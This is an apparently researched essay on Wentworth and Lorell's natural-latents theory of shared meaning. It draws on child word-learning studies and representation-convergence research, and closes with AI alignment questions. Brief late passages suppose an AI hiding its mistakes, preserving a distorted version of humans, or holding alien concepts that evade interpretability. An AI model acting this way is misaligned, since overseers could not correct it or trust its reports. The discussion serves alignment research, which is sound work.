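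Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several gaps in the model. They think the biggest is probably that it doesn't determine which features of a shape or path Alice should cluster on. She might group cups by height, by capacity or by whether they have a handle. She can use nearness in space and time to identify an individual cup, but that doesn't settle which features to use when grouping cups into a category. The definition of shape also fails if the room contains two objects, because it then gives one variable for both. They prove nothing about the model, and it doesn't cover adjectives, adverbs or nouns for things that aren't rigid.

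Wentworth and Lorell also admit that starting from particles is a choice another mind might not make. They suggest recording what happens at each place instead of following each particle, a routine change of description in physics.

### Fido, dog and animal

A commenter on the post asked what happens when a baby sees the family dog, Fido, and her father says "Dog!" He might mean Fido, dogs or animals. Wentworth replied that this was the right kind of question and that they didn't yet know the answer.

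The theorem makes the question harder, because any two natural latents over the same observables must determine each other. Knowing that something is an animal doesn't determine whether it is a dog, so at most one of these categories can be an exact natural latent over a given set of features. This uniqueness lets Alice and Bob translate a concept, but it also prevents them from having concepts at different levels unless each level has its own observables or background assumptions. Condensation allows a hierarchy of latents, but it doesn't explain how the baby knows which one her father means.

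In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) taught new words to three- and four-year-olds. Children who heard a new name for one Dalmatian fairly often extended it to other dogs, but children who heard it for three Dalmatians rarely did. If the word meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians.

Suppose a child starts out thinking a new word is 20 times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian", and one dog in ten is a Dalmatian. Each example that is a Dalmatian is then ten times as likely if the word means "Dalmatian" as if it means "dog". After one such example, "dog" still leads by 2 to 1, but after three, "Dalmatian" leads by 50 to 1. This explains how she chooses between levels, but it assumes she already has the levels and starts out preferring one.

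Children also have preferences about what kind of thing a word names, and some of these fit the teacup model well. In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning*, Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) showed two- and three-year-olds an unfamiliar object and gave it a made-up name. The children tended to extend the name to objects of the same shape, even when the size or texture differed.

However, this preference doesn't extend to substances. In *Ontological Categories Guide Young Children's Inductions of Word Meaning*, Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) found that two-year-olds extended a name for a solid object by its shape, but a name for a substance such as a cream or gel by what it was made of. The children did this whether or not they had learned the grammar that distinguishes "a cup" from "some milk". This supports Wentworth and Lorell's view that the candidate meanings come before the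 words. It also shows that a theory of early nouns has to account for substances as well as shapes.

Other evidence suggests that words shape the candidates too. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones, Landau and colleagues (2002) taught 17-month-olds names for categories of objects that differed in shape, over several weeks. The children then began to apply other new names to objects of the same shape, and outside the laboratory they learned object names faster than children without the training. The features a child uses to learn new words may therefore depend partly on the words the child already knows.

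The preference for kinds over associations is harder for the model to explain. In *Children's Sensitivity to Constraints on Word Meaning* (1984), Markman and Hutchinson showed four- and five-year-olds a picture of something, such as a cow, and asked them to find another one that was the same kind of thing. The children could choose another animal, such as a pig, or something that goes with cows, such as milk. They chose the animal only about a quarter of the time. When the experimenters gave the cow a made-up name and asked for another one with that name, the children chose the animal about two thirds of the time.

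So the children knew both groupings, and hearing a word made them switch from one to the other. Natural latents don't obviously predict this, since a cow and milk carry information about each other just as a cow and a pig do. Children seem to have expectations specifically about words, in addition to the concepts they have formed by looking.

The preference for whole objects raises a similar problem. In *Children's Use of Mutual Exclusivity to Constrain the Meanings of Words*, Markman and Wachtel (1988) found that three- and four-year-olds tended to take a new word as the name of a whole object if they had no name for it yet, and as the name of a part if they already had one. The teacup model explains why the whole cup is an available meaning, because the cup has one shape and one path. But the handle is also rigid and has its own shape and path, so this doesn't explain why children would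 prefer the whole cup.

### Sorting drinks

In July 2024, a month after the two toy models, Wentworth and Lorell published a different account of categories in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*. In its example, a customer and a bartender need to sort drinks the same way. If the bartender sorts by alcohol content and the customer by colour, the customer may want another blue drink and get a pink one of the same strength.

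Wentworth and Lorell's example has eight drinks. Four share one natural latent, two others share a second, and the remaining two share a third. Drinks in different groups share nothing, meaning that describing them together takes about as many bits as describing them separately. Each latent is something like the recipe for one kind of drink.

If the drinks have this structure, they can be sorted in only one way. If we draw a line between every two drinks that share information, each group is a set of connected drinks. Both inductors will find the same groups and roughly equivalent recipes, so pointing at one drink is enough to order another of its kind. Mistakes about a few drinks do little harm, because any two drinks of a kind are enough to recover the recipe.

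The requirement that different kinds share nothing is very strong. All the drinks in a bar are liquids in glasses, so on a strict reading they all belong to one clump. Wentworth and Lorell reply that both inductors already know about liquids and glasses, and only the information beyond this background counts. They suspect that natural latents also organise the background knowledge.

This suggests a way to handle Fido. Dogs and cats have so much in common that the baby first groups them together as animals. Once the baby takes the general facts about animals as given, dogs and cats may separate into their own groups. Wentworth and Lorell mention such a hierarchy of latents but set it aside. They also assume that the customer and the bartender have already divided the room into individual drinks, an assumption they call their "most egregious simplification".

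### Nouns, adjectives and verbs

The bar model differs from the cluster model in more than its mathematics. In the cluster model, the observables are features of a single thing, such as the colour, smell and strength of one drink, and the latent is the kind of drink it is. In the bar model, the observables are whole drinks, and the latent is what drinks of one kind have in common. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in *Interoperable High Level Structures*, a rough set of notes from August 2024, that the two models are not equivalent and can't both be correct and complete.

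Wentworth and Lorell propose that nouns come from latents across objects. Anyone who studied one or two mai tais closely enough could work out the chemical composition that mai tais share, and once they knew it, studying one mai tai would reveal little more about the next. Adjectives would come from latents across the features of one object. Any panel of a car's body, for instance, shows the car's colour. If they are right, the iris check, which they offered as a model of naming things, tested the kind of latent that they now associate with adjectives.

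Adjectives are a separate difficulty because the model does not yet account for how different objects can share a property such as being red. The colour of a car is a latent over parts of the car, and the colour of an apple is a latent over parts of the apple. Wentworth and Lorell sketch two solutions. In the first, they assume that all objects have comparable features, imagine drawing an object at random from several, and look for a latent that remains natural whatever the probability of drawing each object. Colour would then be one variable with the same range of values for every object, and "red" would be one of those values. In the second, they look for a single latent shared by features of many different objects.

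Wentworth and Lorell haven't settled which latents come first. Alice might take it as given that something is an apple and then look for redness, or take colours as given and then look for apples. They also expect adjectives to match less well than nouns between minds with different senses.

In their dialogue later that month, *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, Wentworth argues that the teacup model should also describe an eddy in a stream, with some adjustment for things that aren't rigid. The adjustment would have to be large, because water flows through an eddy and so no particle's path gives the path of the eddy. Alice would do better to watch places in the stream than to follow particles.

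In the same dialogue, Wentworth more boldly suggests that the few types of concept humans use, such as those expressed by nouns, verbs, adjectives and short phrases, cover every natural structure in the world. This version of the natural abstraction hypothesis would be false if, for example, a fluid contained a natural structure of some other type. He thinks such a structure is unlikely, because evolution would have favoured minds that could use it, and people have tried hard for a long time to put their concepts into words.

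It is good that the claim could fail, but the test needs a mathematical definition of each type. Physicists can describe almost any structure in a fluid with a short phrase, so without those definitions it is hard to see which structures wouldn't fit.

*Everything I Know About Semantics I Learned From Music Notation*, a March 2025 post by another LessWrong writer, discusses verbs. Its example is a spring toy that bounces up and down. The toy isn't rigid, but its height and stretch are enough to locate nearly all its atoms, so these two numbers serve the same purpose as a rigid object's path. Most of the time the toy is in free fall and easy to predict. Alice can therefore describe its whole history with only a list of bounces, giving the time each one starts and ends and the speed at which the toy leaves the ground. Musical notation saves space in a similar way, by leaving out the many combinations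 of piano keys that nobody plays.

On this account, some verbs name short events within a path rather than a kind of path. This improves on the teacup model, where "bounce" would have to apply to everything the toy did. It may also explain why a spring and a rubber ball can both bounce, since the same list describes both. But the account doesn't explain why different people would settle on the same verbs. Perhaps "bounce" conveys information that doesn't depend on what is bouncing, or the particles of the spring and the ball move in similar ways.

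In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth writes that his and Lorell's main focus moved away from natural latents that year. For categories, he cites the bar model rather than the iris clusters. He also suggests that one can partly separate a system's components, such as the wires and transistors in a circuit, by looking for parts of a summary that are natural over different pieces of the system. This might help with the problem of two objects in a room.

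He lists what is still missing, including how minds should represent the information in a latent and how to find the laws that connect one latent to another. Verbs that relate two things, such as "eat" or "give", seem to need such laws.

A commenter on the update objected that the work on natural latents doesn't distinguish individual objects, such as a particular tree, from concepts, such as "tree", even though linguists teach this distinction to beginners. The teacup model does distinguish them, since one cup's shape is a latent and "teacup" is a cluster of such shapes. But Wentworth and Lorell didn't specify which features to use when clustering the shapes, and the later posts don't specify them either.

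## Would AI systems share these meanings, and would that help people direct them?

Wentworth and Lorell hope that an AI system could take Bob's place, so that the concepts behind human words would have counterparts inside it. This hope depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth had been working on for about four years when the semantics post appeared. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a LessWrong post critical of the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that a wide variety of minds should converge on the same compact summaries of the world, which contain the information that matters for prediction.

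### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the world contains natural latents, that very different learners come to use them, and that human words name them. The theorem establishes only what follows once a natural latent exists and two minds make the same predictions, so it doesn't prove any of these claims.

Wentworth's best argument that natural latents exist uses the example of a gas. As he explains in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help predict what the gas will do. Even a superintelligence could do no better. This is persuasive, but a gas is very different from a chair or a friendship.

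There may also be too many natural latents. Adragna, a commenter, pointed out that any group of dogs shares whatever makes them dogs, plus anything else its members have in common, such as three legs and grey fur. Ten dogs form 1,013 groups of two or more. The theorem applies equally to all these groups, so only evidence can show which of their latents a learner picks up.

Two minds that hold the same information may still use different concepts, as Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner pointed out in a 2023 critical review of Wentworth's programme. Suppose Alice's latent is a long number, and Bob's is the same number scrambled in a way that is easy to do but practically impossible to undo. Bob's number determines Alice's, so the conditional entropy of Alice's number given Bob's is zero, but nobody could work out Alice's number from Bob's in practice. Wentworth agreed completely and said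 he was working on the problem.

In a milder example, any patch of a gear is enough to work out its speed and temperature, and Alice has a word for each. Bob might instead track speed multiplied by temperature and speed divided by temperature. He can work out the speed from these two numbers, but no single variable in his model corresponds to Alice's word for speed. The reviewers therefore listed a separate assumption that minds settle on a definite set of variables and don't mix them arbitrarily.

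They also thought it a bad sign that nobody had run a major experiment in the two years since Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he ran small experiments to find the right theory and wasn't yet trying to convince anyone else. Another reader complained that the hypothesis is hard to refute because it covers only "most" minds, so any counterexample can count as an exception.

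### Concepts that may need a human brain

Byrnes offered a simpler explanation of why people share concepts, which is that they have nearly the same learning algorithm and grow up in similar surroundings. If that is the whole explanation, the fact that people easily understand one another is no evidence that an AI would understand them. Byrnes doubted that anyone could find a better description of the latents than that they are whatever the human learning algorithm produces, and gave a list of words to show why.

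Wentworth disagreed most firmly about words related to perception. Byrnes argued that "edge", "jagged" and "dappled" depend on how the human visual system is built, since it separates edges from textures in a way that some image-recognition networks do not. He also argued that "behind" implies a person looking at a scene from somewhere. Wentworth answered that features like edges were among the first things researchers found when they looked inside image networks, around 2016. Such concepts may require vision but don't seem to require a human brain, and he thought the same was probably true of "behind". He seems right about that, since anything with a camera has a point of view.

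He partly conceded the point about "salient", which implies that the speaker has something like a spotlight of attention. He guessed that one could describe the spotlight without describing most of the brain's algorithm.

Wentworth largely conceded to Byrnes on other words. "Contaminate" implies somebody with preferences, "too much" implies a background of norms, and "I'm feeling down" relies on a comparison between mood and height. Wentworth noted that an alien mind might form such concepts to predict people, but it would have to model much of the human learning algorithm to do so, so Byrnes's point still held. He also accepted that "butterfingers" and "climbing the corporate ladder" depend on analogy, that analogies make up a large part of language, and that analogy seems to be a central part of how humans learn.

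Byrnes's last examples were "and" and "but", which help a listener follow a sentence as they hear it. Wentworth agreed that these words are specific to human language, but said he cared only about the meanings of sentences that contain them. This reply is slightly hasty, because a listener who doesn't know what "but" does will miss part of such a sentence's meaning.

The concessions matter more for AI safety than for a theory of nouns. Someone who tells an AI not to contaminate the water supply wants it to know that lead is a contaminant and that the chlorine added at the treatment plant is not, which it can't work out from chemistry alone. Wentworth called the list one of the most useful criticisms he had received in four years, and suggested that somebody go through many words and guess which ones other minds would share.

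Byrnes also worried that the research could be dangerous. He thought getting from raw sensation to a good model of the world was the hard part of building human-level AI, so he had strong misgivings about inviting people to solve it. The authors' side replied that someone can know what the right latents are without knowing how to learn them efficiently, and that their toy models don't specify how learning happens. They admitted some risk, but expected results of this kind to be several large steps away from making AI more capable. That is fair for the toy models, though a theory good enough to guide interpretability might be closer to making AI more capable.

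### Do trained networks agree?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks converge on one representation of reality as they grow, whether they learn from text, images or other data. They tested it on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions. For each pair, they used an image model to find the ten pictures most similar to the picture, and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to the caption. The score was the proportion of neighbours the two lists had in common. Wentworth and Lorell cited this work in 2025 as evidence that minds converge.

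In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with far more data. The two models shared 13.5 per cent of their neighbours when there were 1,024 pairs to choose from, but 0.8 per cent when there were 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because there are no better options, whereas in a large one the image model matches cars in the same pose and the language model matches captions about the same make of car. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data continued to agree as the collection grew. Image and language models also continued to agree about broad neighbourhoods, each containing 1 per cent of the collection.

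This result is less damaging to natural latents than to the Platonic hypothesis. A caption rarely reveals a car's pose, so the pose is not redundant between picture and caption, and the theory gives no reason to expect a language model to represent it. Most everyday nouns also name fairly broad categories. However, Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions did not fix the problem, which they should have done if missing detail were the whole explanation.

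Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, studied how networks use their representations. For each word, they calculated the direction in a network's internal activity that most increases the chance of producing that word. They then compared how 1,456 words were arranged in 23 language models from five families. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, models from different families scored 0.78 in their late layers, compared with 0.002 when the researchers shuffled the words.

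They next looked for a rotation that would line up one network's directions with another's, fitting it on some words and testing it on others. Between language models, a rotation was 92 per cent as good at steering the output as the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew. A rotation also worked between text and images. They took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in a model trained only on text, rotated it into a model that processes images, and added it to that model's representation of a photograph of a dog. The second model then identified an elephant.

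This is good evidence that networks share many concepts and that researchers can find the translation. Rotations also worked on image classifiers that had never seen text, but people had chosen the 1,000 categories those classifiers learned. So all the networks learned from material that people had already divided up with human concepts. A test that starts with a list of English words also cannot discover a concept that English has no word for.

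*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports clearer limits in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models resembled one another mainly in how they processed their inputs, and much less in the later steps toward an answer. They were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks scored 0.864 for similarity and trained ones only 0.612, so a high score may reflect shared design rather than learning. Shared design can't explain Murphy and Brostow's elephant, though, because an untrained network has learned nothing about elephants.

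There is less evidence on whether networks share meanings with people. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision and language models converge on subtle distinctions that match human judgments. This is encouraging, but these models also learned from material that people produced.

None of these studies measured mediation or redundancy, and there seems to be no published test of whether the concepts in a trained network are natural latents. The closest is an informal experiment that Wentworth described in a comment. He compared image-generating networks trained on the same data and found that when two of them produced nearly the same picture, the ways it could vary were roughly the same in both. Within one network, distant parts of the picture depended on the same few internal variables and were otherwise close to independent. This resembles redundancy and mediation,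 but Wentworth called it "rough heuristic testing".

### What a researcher would look for

Wentworth and Lorell describe interpretability researchers as "throwing darts in the dark" because nobody can tell them exactly what a human concept is. If the teacup model were right, researchers could look for the concept of a cup's shape as a signal that is redundant across moments and mediates between them. Wentworth expects them to find a promising signal in a network by whatever method they like, then check whether it meets both conditions.

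Suppose a researcher finds a signal that either half of a video determines to within 0.05 bits. Suppose also that a person watching the video has a concept that mediates between the two halves with an error of 0.02 bits. By the approximate theorem, the person's concept leaves at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the signal. This bound would measure how closely the concept and the signal match.

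The researcher can measure only the network's mediation error, and must assume the person's. The researcher must also assume that the person and the network make the same predictions. It is also unclear how to check the network. Statistics on a sample of videos are easy to collect, but they may not hold for unusual inputs. Wentworth called it a big open question whether researchers would have to examine the network's mechanism instead.

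### When the AI predicts better than people do

A very capable AI will not make the same predictions as a person, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to it, but part of the argument still holds. Suppose that, in the earlier example with two blocks of numbers, an AI discovers that X2 always equals X1. To translate Alice's "low" and "high", it only needs to share her prediction that the label computed from X1 always matches the label computed from X2. But its own latent must now contain the exact number, which Alice can't work out from her label. People may therefore have trouble understanding an AI that predicts better than they do, even if it understands them well.

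The AI may also find that Alice's concept was a mistake. Someone who identifies fish both by their shape and by how they breathe will expect the two tests to agree until they learn about whales, which are shaped like fish but breathe air. In the better model, "fish" defined this way is no longer redundant, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

### Pointing an AI at a concept

Wentworth's plan, as updated in 2025, is to understand agency and abstraction well enough for interpretability to work reliably in new situations, look through an AI's concepts for a good goal, and then "Retarget the Search". The last step assumes that the AI has a general process for finding ways to reach a goal, and that people can give this process a goal of their choosing.

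People can use shared meanings to direct an AI only if a translation of the human concept exists in the AI, people can find it, and the AI acts on it. The theorem concerns only whether the translation exists. Finding it runs into the problem of the scrambled number, and the mathematics of natural latents does not cover an AI's goals.

In the June 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers what would happen if no usable translation existed. Without one, an AI could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words meant. It might try to keep "humans" around but preserve something nobody would call human. Wentworth gives this scenario a weight of about 10 to 20 per cent, and thinks a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe would be reasonable if it were true.

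Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, replied that he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but that he expects the match with human concepts to be worse for concepts about action, and much worse for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. An AI that never experiences effort may have nothing that corresponds to "easy to understand". Human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, also depend on the thinker's workings, as do most of the words that Byrnes persuaded Wentworth to give up.

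One commenter gave a good reason to be less pessimistic. An AI that has to predict people will do better if it represents what they value, much as a teacher who knows the right answer finds it easier to predict students' mistakes. The commenter added that this gives no reason to expect the AI to share those values.

Yudkowsky suspected that the larger disagreement was over whether current training methods can point an AI in any intended direction, even when a translation exists. Wentworth replied that they hardly disagreed about this, since he doesn't expect such training to work either and places his hopes in techniques like retargeting.

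A commenter on the 2025 update thought retargeting made little sense, because a mind's values are spread messily throughout it, with no single place that holds a goal. Another replied that people can easily ask themselves what they would do if they wanted something else, and that the resulting plans are not much worse than their usual ones. The first commenter accepted this for a ten-minute task but not for one lasting decades, and gave the example of a clever person alone on an island for fifty years, whose brain has been edited to keep them working on one problem in number theory. Sooner or later that person would wonder why they were doing it, and an edit that prevented such questions would probably also damage the curiosity they need to solve the problem.

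This is a strong objection to a single edit, though an AI doesn't have to be built like a person. After several hours of thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, but not about human values, which are a much stranger target.

### The part that does not translate

A theory of shared concepts leaves out the concepts that minds don't share. A commenter on the semantics post thought this a strange choice for people worried about AI safety. In the commenter's example, if Alice is trying to understand Bob and a key step in his reasoning makes no sense to her, she should conclude that she has failed to understand him rather than leave the step out.

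Wentworth answered that the passage was about two humans and applied less directly to AI. He also thought there was a substantial chance that AIs would use many alien concepts, and largely agreed that, if so, those concepts would be the most important part of the problem. He still wanted to understand the shared concepts first.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) compares an AI that reasons in terms of exotic physics to a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a bag of electronics. The physicist might be willing to explain and still not be understood. In this case the difficulty comes from the AI knowing more than people do, so progress in AI would make it worse.

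People may not need to understand everything about an AI to use it safely. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image classifiers are reliable enough for real use even though they make mistakes no human would make, and suggests that AIs with alien motives might likewise be safe enough. But an AI with its own aims might have a reason to hide its mistakes, which a classifier does not.

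The commenter who raised the objection proposed a stricter test. People would fully understand a network only if they could use translated concepts alone to reproduce everything it can do, including abilities that never show up in testing. Finding a natural latent inside a network would not be enough to pass this test, since the latent may match a human concept perfectly while the network uses something else to plan.
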